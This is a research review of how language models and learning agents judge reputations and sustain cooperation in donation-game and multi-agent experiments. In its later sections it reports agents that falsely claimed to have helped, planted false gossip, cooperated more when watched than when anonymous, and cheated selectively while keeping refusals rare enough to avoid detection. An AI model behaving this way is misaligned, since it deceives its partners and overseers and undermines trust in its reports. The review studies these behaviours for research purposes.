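| Grok 2 (xAI) | 100 | 0 | 72 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 100 | 3 | 62 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
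| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 |

The models nearly agreed about good recipients but not about bad ones. Nineteen of the 21 approved of helping a good person essentially every time, and all but Llama 2 7B usually disapproved of refusing to help one. Fifteen approved of helping a bad person in at least 95% of prompts, but approval of refusing to help one ranged from 1% to 84%.

Most of the models therefore fall between image scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing, and simple standing, which excuses a refusal to help a bad person. In most families, the newer and larger models are closer to simple standing. A developer's general approach does not determine which norm its models follow. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of refusing to help a bad person in 14% of prompts, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 62%.

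### Whether discrimination pays under a model's norm

A short calculation shows why the answers about bad recipients matter so much. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and consults one shared record. Good standing brings a benefit b at the next chance to receive help. If the model approves of helping with probability H and of refusing with probability R, then helping instead of refusing brings an expected gain of b(H − R) and costs c. Helping pays when

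H − R > c/b.

Discrimination is advantageous only if this is true when the recipient is good and false when the recipient is bad. If b is five times c, helping a good person must raise the chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points, and helping a bad person must raise it by less than 20.

Nearly every model passes the first half of this test, but most fail the second. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, helping a bad person raises the chance of approval by 82 percentage points, so a self-interested player helps everyone. Under GPT-4o's norm, the rise is 31 points, which is still too large to pass. Only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 pass both halves when the error rate is 1%, and Grok 2 narrowly fails.

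If b is only twice c, the limit rises to 50 points and 11 models pass. So with these mixed norms, a more valuable favour can make discriminators easier to displace even under a shared record, which doesn't happen there with a pure leading-eight norm. Total cooperation can still rise with the value of the favour, because a smaller share of discriminators can then keep defectors out.

The simulations by Pires and colleagues add chance and let people change strategies. Each of the 100 simulated people always helps, always refuses, or helps only those with a good reputation. Everyone sees every act and adopts the model's judgment of it.

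With b/c = 5 and a shared record, cooperation under the pure norms ranges from 24% for shunning to 96% for stern judging. Most of the language models produce between 50% and 75%, roughly the levels for image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one whose norm brings cooperation close to the maximum. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro follow no recognised norm but still produce fairly high cooperation, as the calculation would suggest.

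GPT-4o does worse than its similarity to simple standing would suggest. Pires and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes approving of people who refuse to help good recipients, which lets defectors gain good reputations. A benchmark that measures only whether a model usually gives the right answer could easily miss the small gap between 0% and 20% in the second column.

The worst flaw of image scoring is that it leaves only 34% of discriminators in good standing when the error rate is 1%. A little leniency towards justified refusals repairs this. If a discriminator has probability x of looking good after meeting a good recipient and y after meeting a bad one, the share in good standing settles at y/(1 − x + y). Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm the share is 88%, even though the model approves of only one justified refusal in seven, and the chain of refusals mostly stops. However, unconditional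 helpers still earn more than discriminators, and defectors can then exploit the helpers.

### The best judge for a shared record is the worst for private opinions

Pires and colleagues tested the same norms in populations where everyone keeps private opinions. Cooperation falls to nearly zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which produces only moderate cooperation with a shared record, produces almost as much without one.

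The differences in the table explain the reversal. If two observers disagree about a recipient, a norm that depends on the recipient's standing will make them disagree about the donor too, which is how the disagreement cascade spreads. Under Llama 3.3 70B's norm, the chance of approval differs between good and bad recipients by 74 points for a donor who helps and 80 points for one who refuses. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the differences are 4 and 13 points, so disagreements spread much less.

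The ranking of language models as judges of reputation therefore depends on how people will use them. A platform that publishes one verdict per person would do best with a norm like Llama 3.3 70B's. If a million people each run their own assistant with its own memory, that norm is about the worst choice. Newer models have generally moved away from image scoring, which helps in the first setting and hurts in the second.

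The simulation also assumes that everybody uses the same model. Two groups that relied on different models would disagree even if both had the same complete evidence. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a 96% chance of approving of someone who helps a person in bad standing, compared with 27% for Llama 3.3 70B. Pires and colleagues suggest studying mixed populations in future work. Mixing models should hurt norms like stern judging most, for the same reason that private opinions do.

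### What happens when the prompt asks for more cooperation

An operator who disliked a model's norm might tell it what to aim for. Pires and colleagues tried four extra instructions on four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Microsoft's Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In one, they told the models that the verdict could affect whether others help in future and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, and all four models moved towards image scoring.

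When Gemini 1.5 Pro was instructed to maximise cooperation, its approval of helping a bad person rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. Helping a bad person had been 8 points less likely to win approval than refusing, but after the instruction it was 43 points more likely, so discriminators are no longer stable at b/c = 5. The instruction therefore makes the model a worse judge for a shared record, though a better one for private opinions. The models seem to respond to the goal by approving of each act of help and condemning each refusal, including the refusals that keep defectors out.

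Asking the models whether their verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged failure to cooperate made all four stricter about refusals. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Telling the models to imagine themselves in the donor's place raised Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad person from 53% to 84% but halved Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good one. When told to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good person in 2% of prompts, down from 85%, and called almost everyone bad, whatever they had done. A one-sentence instruction was enough to break the norm in this model, although the other three did not react this way.

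More explicit guidance may work better. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the three-player game in which people contribute to a common pot. They asked the models about each situation 50 times and called the two actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the answers. When the models were given only the facts of the game, their judgments largely matched those of image scoring.

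The researchers then added background to the prompt. In one version they summarised what the leading eight norms have in common, and in another they stated the aim of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders and added that withholding help can be an acceptable sanction. Both texts made the models more likely to approve of withholding help, especially when both co-players were bad. The stable norms for this game also require a good player to withhold help when exactly one co-player is bad, but the models approved of that in only a minority of cases.

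The two sets of prompts had opposite effects, probably because of what they tell the model about refusals. A bare request for cooperation pushed models towards image scoring, whereas an explanation that refusal can serve cooperation pushed them away from it. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, games and questions. Still, it is some evidence against assuming that newer models will develop better norms on their own, since GPT-5 is one generation later than GPT-4o, yet its verdicts without guidance were closer to image scoring. Both models are now about a year old or more, and neither study covers their replacements.

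### Names, gender and context

A record-keeper should judge an act the same way no matter who performs it. Averaged over 21 models, changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted approval by up to almost 10%. The models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Differences were larger when the two names came from different regions, and larger for refusals than for acts of help.

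A biased model does more harm in a community where many people are already in bad standing. Suppose the model approves of justified refusals by one group 55% of the time and by another 45%. If 96% of the population is in good standing, people rarely have reason to refuse anyone, and the two groups' standing differs by less than half a percentage point. If half the population is in bad standing, the difference grows to about five points.

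This estimate assumes that the verdict on each new act replaces the old one. In a record that adds verdicts up or keeps them for years, even a small bias would accumulate and could lead to exclusion.

Context affected the models' judgments more than names did. Models were almost 40% less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad person when the prompt named a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits than when it left both vague. Some of this is reasonable, since refusing somebody money for food is worse than refusing an unspecified favour. But it also gives whoever describes the act considerable influence over the verdict, so people who have refused help can gain from a vague description and people with a grievance from a detailed one. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, were fairly consistent when the description changed. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were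 especially sensitive to such changes, even though one of these two had the best norm for a shared record.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 frequently declined to call someone good or bad on so little information, most often when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these responses out of the averages, so the norms reported for these models reflect only the cases they judged. Declining may well be the better answer to a one-paragraph story about a stranger, but a working reputation system would still need a rule for handling missing verdicts. Those verdicts would mostly concern donors who refused to help, and judgments of such refusals are what distinguish the norms.

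### A machine that gives and refuses help

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, add artificial agents to the game as players with a fixed strategy rather than as judges. The population has 100 members and a shared record, and favours are worth twice their cost. Without the agents, defectors dominate. Four discriminating agents are enough to produce high cooperation under simple standing and stern judging, and they also help under image scoring. If favours are worth only 1.1 times their cost, about 15 agents are needed.

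These agents promote cooperation by changing which strategies benefit people. A lone discriminator among defectors has no one to reward its good reputation, and each added agent is another partner who will reward it. Agents that always help reward defectors as much as cooperators, so the people around them keep refusing to help. Agents that always refuse destroy any existing cooperation.

Cooperation also depends on the agents' own reputations. When everyone regards the discriminating agents as good whatever they do, cooperation becomes possible even under shunning. When everyone regards them as bad, a small number of them still increases cooperation, but a larger number reduces it, partly because the agents refuse to cooperate with one another.

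*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) tests the harder case of private opinions. It replaces the scattered agents with a single one, or equivalently many copies that share one memory. Each person has a fraction s of their meetings with this agent and the rest with other people. The agent cannot disagree with itself, but it does not announce its opinions, so people influenced by it still form their own. People judge each other by one of the four norms but judge the agent only by whether it helped, an assumption based on research into how people assess machines.

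Without the agent, cooperation is close to zero under every norm except image scoring, where it stays below 65%. Under simple standing, a discriminating agent produces high cooperation even if it takes part in only a small share of meetings. Under stern judging and shunning, it has little effect until that share passes a critical level, when cooperation suddenly becomes nearly universal. An agent that always helps lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, because it replaces meetings in which a human discriminator might have rewarded good conduct and helps defectors as much as everyone else.

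*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) attributes the agent's greater ability to tell people apart to the number of its interactions and to the simpler way in which people judge it. The equations suggest another reason, which is that the agent counts itself as good. When somebody refuses to help it, there is no question of whether the recipient deserved help, so the refusal gives the agent clear evidence about that person.

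### Why cooperation arrives suddenly

A simplified version of the model accounts for the jump. Suppose that people judge each other by stern judging but either always help or always refuse, so that only the agent discriminates. Other people then treat helpers and defectors alike, and the whole reward for helping comes from the agent. If the agent thinks well of a share A of helpers and a share D of defectors, helping pays when

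s(A − D) > c/b.

With b/c = 3, errors of 1% and s = 0.5, the agent rates 34% of people in a population of defectors as good, because refusing to help a defector in bad standing appears justified. It would rate 66% of helpers as good. The left side is then about 0.16, well below the required 0.33, so nobody gains by starting to help.

In a population of helpers, the same agent judges others much more accurately because almost every refusal is now a refusal to help somebody good. It judges 96% of helpers and 3% of defectors to be good. The left side rises to 0.47, which makes helping clearly worthwhile. Cooperation therefore helps sustain itself by improving the evidence the agent uses to judge others.

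Each state can therefore persist at s = 0.5. In this simplified version, defectors start to decline only when the agent accounts for about 67% of meetings, but once everyone helps, cooperation survives until the agent's share falls to about 37%. The full simulation has the same feedback, but its thresholds will differ because it includes human discriminators and random changes of strategy.

The results also show that cooperation can increase without people agreeing more about each other. Under simple standing, the agent raises cooperation and reduces disagreement among people, but under shunning it raises both cooperation and disagreement. Disagreement rises under shunning because, before the agent arrives, nearly everyone thinks nearly everyone else is bad, so people mostly agree that others don't deserve help. If 2% of observers think well of somebody, two randomly chosen observers disagree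 about that person only 4% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if half of observers think well of them.

Under stern judging, cooperation still jumps when people judge the agent by the same norm as they judge each other, but disagreement among people stays at its maximum. Their opinions of one another remain useless, and they help because the agent makes helping worthwhile. This is consistent with the previous section's result that discriminators need agreement, because these people have mostly stopped being discriminators.

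### When people leave discrimination to the agent

Once cooperation is established, most people in the simulation help unconditionally and only a minority still discriminate. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the agent. In their shared-record model, by contrast, introducing a few agents mostly made people better discriminators themselves.

Delegation has little downside while the agent works. The simulations do not cover what happens if the agent fails, so the rest of this discussion is inference from the equations and the older theory of drift towards unconditional helping.

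If the agent shuts down, s falls to zero and defectors immediately do better than helpers. The remaining human discriminators would then have to keep defectors from spreading. With b/c = 3 and perfect information, they would need to make up at least a third of the population, and with private opinions under stern judging, even a large share might not be enough. Turning the agent back on might not restore cooperation, because in the simplified model an agent with half of all meetings can preserve cooperation but cannot restart it.

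The agent could also keep running but be fooled. At s = 0.5 and b/c = 3, defectors do better than helpers once they can get a good rating from the agent about 30% of the time. If the agent accounts for only 40% of meetings, 12% is enough. Because the agent uses the same methods in every meeting, a trick that works for one defector works for any other who learns it. Defectors therefore have an incentive to look for errors that the agent repeats across meetings.

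Such a system would give little warning before it failed, because nearly everyone keeps helping until then and the cooperation rate doesn't reflect the loss of human discriminators. An operator could get a better indication by occasionally testing how people treat known defectors when the agent is absent.

The collapse may be slower in practice, because real people may keep habits of caution that bring them no immediate gain, and an operator who notices the fault within days could restore the agent before many people have changed their behaviour. But checking reputations takes no effort in the model. Where it does take effort, people would have another reason to leave it to the machine.

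### Do people accept a machine's verdicts?

No humans took part in any of these simulations. The work on language models assumes that people adopt every verdict, a stronger assumption than necessary. In the previous section's calculation for a single source of gossip, discriminators using stern judging can resist defectors at b/c = 5 if people accept the source's word about a third of the time, but high cooperation requires them to accept it much more often.

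The most relevant experiments concern the same act that the language models disagree about. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes studies in which participants read about an employee who refuses to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness. Theorists treat the refusal as plainly justified, while image scoring counts it as plainly bad. Most participants rated it close to neutral, rather like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also did not commit to either judgment.

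The researchers then showed participants a manager's verdict on the employee. In the first study, whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference, though people were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict from either. In the second study, participants saw two opposing verdicts side by side. They preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no preference when the verdicts were reversed.

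This finding is mildly encouraging for norms such as simple standing, which depend on people accepting that some refusals are justified. The researchers tentatively explain it by suggesting that an AI might be able to call a refusal justified without seeming vindictive. The finding does not support the idea that people will adopt whatever an AI concludes. The participants also had nothing at stake and did not go on to decide whom to help.

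*A moral Turing test* (2026), a study published by Google DeepMind, is consistent with this. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by either people or language models. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not agree with one source more than the other. If people cannot reliably tell whose reasoning they are reading, a label naming the source of a verdict may influence them as much as the verdict's content.

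Labels seem to matter more when the machine is a partner. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on experiments in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation once they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions. When they could not tell, they behaved normally, and many quietly used the AI themselves. This is a problem for the simulated agent, which depends on people judging it by its actions. If they start out thinking badly of it, the shared-record model predicts that a few such agents will help cooperation but many will reduce it.

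### An experiment with children and a robot

There is some direct evidence that people track a machine's reputation. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 and analysed the choices of 116. Each child watched a robot play a game with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate, and then played with the robot. The robot cooperated in front of half the children and refused in front of the rest. Of those who had seen it cooperate, 81% cooperated, compared with 36% of those who had seen it refuse.

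The gap is large, and the children were responding to how the robot had treated someone else. But the game was a version of the stag hunt, not the donation game. A child could keep three LEGO bricks or risk them by cooperating, which left the child with five if the robot also cooperated and none if it didn't. Even a selfish child would therefore cooperate if they thought the robot was more than 60% likely to do the same. The children may have been using the robot's past conduct only to predict what it would do next, not to reward or punish it. Such a prediction is useless in the donation game, because the recipient makes no choice.

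The researchers also asked whether a robot could learn to cooperate from the way children treat it. They simulated three standard learning algorithms, each of which tries both actions and gradually chooses the one that has brought larger rewards more often. Every new opponent had seen the robot's last move and cooperated at the rates measured in the experiment. When the bricks had the same value as in the experiment, two of the algorithms learned to cooperate, while the third, Thompson sampling, needed a larger reward for mutual cooperation. None of the three learned to cooperate when that reward was less than half its experimental value.

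Strict discriminators can make it harder for an algorithm to learn to cooperate. UCB1, one of the two successful algorithms, could stop cooperating altogether when simulated opponents almost never trusted a robot that had just refused. After a refusal, 36% of the children would still cooperate, so a robot that tries cooperating again earns an average of 1.8 bricks on its first attempt, compared with three for refusing. If nobody forgives it, the attempt earns nothing. The higher payoff comes only after the next child has seen the robot cooperate, and a program that relies only on its average earnings for each action may never reach that point.

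In 2025, Pires listed studies of how people assign reputations to machines as work in progress. The experiments so far test separate steps, such as whether people accept a verdict or whether they react to what a robot did. None has run long enough to show whether cooperation lasts among people who rely on an AI's verdicts.

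## Groups of language-model agents that track one another

In the simulations so far, most players represented people, and the machine was a judge or a partner. But software agents, programs in which a language model makes decisions for somebody, will increasingly deal with one another. In a group made up only of such agents, the only human habits of trust are those the models learned from human writing.

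*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study of agents that track one another, in which language models played a version of the donation game. The agents could see one another's past conduct through a central source, and the game had a fixed length. When players know which round is the last, they have no selfish reason to cooperate. Nobody can reward help given in the last round, so a selfish player refuses to help then. Helping in the round before therefore gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation in such a game is better evidence of a model's habits than of the effect of reputation.

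### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, also tested games without a known end. They told every agent that it was selfish, rational and far-sighted, and that the donation game would continue indefinitely. Donors and recipients swapped roles after each round and no pair met twice, so no agent could repay a favour directly. Only the recipient saw what the donor had done. In the gossip version, the recipient then posted a short message to a permanent log that every agent could read. The message took one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

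Suppose that everyone helps anyone who has no reported refusal, and that all reports are true. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round from now, relative to the same payoff today. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the one after, and so on, which is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) in total. A donor who refuses saves c and gets nothing from then on. Helping therefore pays when

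γ ≥ c/b.

This condition has the same form as the 1998 one, but with patience replacing the chance of recognising a defector. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99, which is high enough to meet it. But a group in which everybody always refuses to help is also stable, so the calculation shows only that cooperation is possible. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

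| Model | Class | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, ordinary mode | chat | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | reasoning | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0 | 69 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, six of which did not cooperate at all without it. The three lowest cooperation rates with gossip have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so some of those groups must have cooperated much less than others. Earnings within the Kimi and Qwen groups were nearly equal, which suggests that cooperation failed across whole groups rather than that a few members were shut out.

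These tests were also short. An agent that always helped earned one point each time and ended with a score of +4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. That is enough to show that cooperation can start, but far too few to show the slow drift towards unconditional helping that undermines discriminators in the older models.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed the incentives more closely than chat models. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, whereas some chat models went on helping. Reasoning models also criticised defectors more often, while chat models tended to describe refusals neutrally. Here, reasoning made models cooperate when a good reputation benefited them and stop when it didn't, whereas some earlier research had found that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

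Zhu and colleagues call their system decentralised because no authority assigns scores. Each agent reaches its own verdict, but all of them read the same permanent log. This shared evidence should keep their opinions closer together than in the models of private opinions, where disagreement destroys cooperation.

The agents also share a language. When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which digit meant good, and several models still did worse even when told. The agents need no explanation of criticism, because every model has learned from human writing what it means and what usually follows from it. These groups therefore still depend on what people have written, even though no people take part.

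### Agents that choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whom to deal with. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers described some as caring about collective welfare and others as selfish. Each agent rated itself and kept a private file on the others, with a written description and a score from −1 to 1. After a meeting, it updated the file, decided whether to keep the other agent as a possible partner, and could pass on gossip.

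The agents faced three situations. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, a trustee received an investment that then doubled, and could break the agreement on how to share it. The percentages below are cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

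| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Ratings but no gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The second row shows the results without gossip, where an agent rates a partner only on its own dealings with that partner. This is direct reciprocity with a choice of partners, and it produces nearly all the cooperation. Gossip, which makes reciprocity indirect, adds only two to four percentage points, so the experiment is mainly evidence for direct reciprocity. Direct experience is useful among 20 agents who can meet again, but it would be of little use in a population of a million.

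The design also limited the effect of gossip. An agent could drop a partner because of what it heard, but could not add one it knew only through gossip. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Praise that cannot win anyone a new partner has little effect, so gossip might have mattered more if agents could have added partners because of good reports.

### Accurate records that helped little

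The least encouraging result comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash were each told to maximise their own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player common pot game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

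The models scored 7 with no mechanism, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. Playing repeatedly against the same partner raised this to 59. With a new partner each round and a record of that partner's last three rounds, they scored 32. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners, lowered the score to 23. The models scored 70 when they delegated decisions to a mediator and 80 when they signed binding contracts.

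In theory the richer records should have helped, because they show whether a refusal was justified. Milinski attributed people's reliance on image scoring to their inability to keep track of the chain of earlier decisions, and part of the hopeful case for AI is that a machine can. These models were given the chain and did no better. The drop from 32 to 23 may be chance, since the standard errors are 14 and 10 points, so it is safer to conclude that the extra detail did not help than that it did harm.

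Further tests on the prisoner's dilemma suggest that the agents had trouble using the records. Reputation worked better when the agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when another round was less likely, even though a shorter future makes a good reputation less valuable. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle long histories better.

The agents defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, as discriminators should. Yet they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If that pattern reflects how they read the records, a record of cooperation was worth less than no record, and an agent would gain by starting again under a new identity. The pattern could also arise because blank records occur at the start of a game, when players may be more willing to cooperate with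 anyone.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Zhu and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | one model at a time | 20 copies of one model, some prosocial | six models, mixed |
| Partners | assigned, never the same twice | assigned or chosen, can recur | assigned at random each round |
| What agents see | every recipient's written verdict | their own ratings and gossip | exact records of recent rounds |
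| Result without reputation | 0–36% | 9–19% | 7 out of 100 |
| Result with reputation | 60–100% | 85–98% | 32, or 23 with richer records |

The length of the game is probably not the main explanation. Tewolde and colleagues continued each game with probability 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up one point and the other player gains two, so a continuation probability of 0.5 would be enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation. Reputation also worked better when they made the expected game even shorter.

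The form of the information is a more likely cause. In the gossip experiment, a witness had already praised or blamed the act, and in RepuNet each agent had to write down a judgement of its partner. CoopEval gave agents accurate facts and left them to work out what those facts implied. Two results support this explanation. Bare digits did worse than written gossip, and RepuNet's agents cooperated much less when they gossiped without forming ratings. A direct test would give CoopEval's agents judgements instead of records and change nothing else.

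The mix of agents also affects cooperation. Agents that all run on the same model are likely to read a record the same way. Cooperation should be harder to sustain among models that judge the same act differently, as the comparison of their norms in human populations suggested. CoopEval's mix also included GPT-4o, which sometimes recognised the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A few such players can damage the records of everyone who responds to them. RepuNet's setup was nearly the opposite, since it started with some prosocial agents and let the others seek them out.

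The games also differ in how easily a player can punish one offender. A donor in the donation game can refuse a single defector. When three players share a pot, withholding a contribution also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. The models tested in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, where this problem does not arise.

### Whether agents behave better when watched

Reputation works only if agents consider their own record as well as their partner's. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured the effect of each separately in five small open models playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each partner a public score from −5 to 5 with a matching history. In half of the trials, they told the agent that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

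The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and 12 points more often when they were watched. For the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, the differences were 37 and 4 points. On average, both groups therefore responded more to a partner's reputation than to being watched.

This helps defectors, because a reputation system deters only those who expect to suffer from a bad record. A record built from observed interactions would also make the reasoning models look more cooperative than they are when unobserved. In the anonymous trials, these models sometimes defected more against partners with the top score than against those one point below, perhaps because the most trustworthy partner is the safest to exploit.

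The effect of observation may be small because being observed had no consequences. Each game lasted one round, so the promised future opponents never appeared, and an agent concerned only with that round's payoff could ignore them. The prompt may also matter. In a separate test with repeated play, Jung and colleagues reminded one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder did not improve the behaviour of an instruction-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues told all their agents to be far-sighted from the start, which may be one reason the prospect of gossip affected them so strongly.

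### Agents that have to learn what reputation is

Language models are trained on text about reputation before they play. Reinforcement-learning programs offer a comparison because they start without this knowledge and gradually favour the actions that have earned them more. If they develop reputation from payoffs alone, then reputation does not depend on human culture. Three projects from 2026 come close to testing this, but each gives the learners some help.

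Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain why the problem is hard in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. An agent that helps gives something up immediately, but is rewarded only after a witness has sent a signal, other agents have changed their opinion, and one of them has met the helper. By then the learner has done many other things and cannot tell which action earned the reward. Agents trained with standard learning methods acted the same way whatever their partner's reputation, and in the main test they learned to give almost nothing.

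To solve this, the researchers had the learner model how each other agent acts and judges, then use those models to calculate how a change in its own conduct would eventually affect its income. The learner earned 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, or 79% when each pair met in only one round of matches, so that reputation was the only link between agents. But it was the only learner in a population that already followed fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows that a newcomer can learn to adapt to an existing reputation system, which is easier than creating one.

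In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had whole groups learn together. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five, formed opinions of their neighbours by a fixed rule, and averaged those opinions with those of nearby agents. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputation always ended up defecting.

The reward explains much of this. Wu and Silva added each agent's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its payoff in every round. Defecting in this game gains exactly one point, whatever the others do, while the best reputation adds two points more per round than the worst. So the agents had a reason to cooperate even if nobody treated them differently because of their reputation. The bonus also helps explain why cooperation hardly changed with the distance that gossip travelled, since it used the whole group's average opinion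 in every case.

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested COOPER, the method that comes closest to learning from payoffs alone, on groups of ten agents. The agents learn how to judge as well as how to act, and they get no bonus for good standing. In a donation game where helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, they reached high cooperation, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. However, COOPER also trains agents to keep their opinions close to their neighbours' average. This makes cooperation substantially easier to reach, because in Murase and Hilbe's theory stable discrimination depends on agreement.

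The same pair of agents could meet again, and direct experience mattered more than gossip. Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues removed gossip, but it never appeared when they removed the agents' ability to judge partners from their own dealings. In fully connected groups, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to help those they had just refused. This emergent norm looks more like taking turns than like any of the leading eight norms, and an outsider who applied a human norm to such a group would misjudge it.

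Learned cooperation can also be strategic. Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among agents with fixed strategies, including two that helped everybody. It cooperated reliably with the agents that checked reputations and slightly less with the two that did not, while keeping its refusals rare enough that word would not spread. This kind of cheating would be hard to detect with a simple threshold on a shared record.

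### Lies and lasting exclusion

Most of these experiments use honest information. CoopEval's records are accurate, Wu and Silva's agents report their opinions truthfully, and Ren and colleagues did not plant false gossip in their main experiments. In the most direct attack, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared the log with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping the attackers.

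An agent can do this even if it never meets the same partner twice. If it helped somebody who then accused it of refusing, it knows the accuser lied. If a highly praised agent refuses to help it, it has reason to doubt the praise. This defence depends on such encounters, so it should weaken as the population grows and each agent meets a smaller share of the others.

The rules of the game also limited the attack. Only a recipient could report on a donor, and no pair met twice, so each attacker could accuse a given agent at most once. If attackers followed the same rules, and each agent was a donor four times as in the main experiment, at most two of the four reports about an agent could be false. This limit would not hold in a Sybil attack, where one party can create identities freely.

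In another version, donors could post reports about themselves. Strong reasoning models stayed mostly honest and cooperative, while weaker ones sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their long-run earnings. This is reassuring about capable models in this game, but their honesty depended on the payoffs. In the proof that gossip can sustain cooperation, a recipient earns the same whether its report is true or false, so even a small bribe would give it a reason to lie. Lin and colleagues' learner chooses its signals purely for their effect on its own income. In one population, it learned to raise the standing of a partner that became more generous when well regarded.

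None of these experiments tracks what happens to an honest agent after a false accusation. Zhu and colleagues measure the average gap in earnings between ordinary agents and attackers, which could stay positive even if one slandered agent lost all its partners. Under the strategy in their proof, that agent would lose them all, because everyone permanently refuses an agent after a single report of refusal. The language models may be less strict, but the proof shows that the threat that keeps selfish agents honest can also make one error irreversible.

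RepuNet can lead to the same result more slowly. Its cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off agents with low ratings. Ren and colleagues count this as a success because the isolated agents had behaved badly. But an agent that others had misjudged would also lose partners, and with them most of its chances to show that the rating was wrong. Later praise might improve its score, but under RepuNet's rules praise alone could not restore a tie.

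The closest to direct evidence of exclusion comes from Wu and Silva's second game, Harvest. Ten learners gather apples that stop growing back if the group strips a patch bare, and they can use a beam to remove one another from play temporarily. Agents without reputation exhausted the apples and collected about 50 each, while those with reputation collected more than 110. Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the largest harvest but also the least equal one. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone targeted agents with bad reputations, and that repeated removal left those agents few chances to recover.

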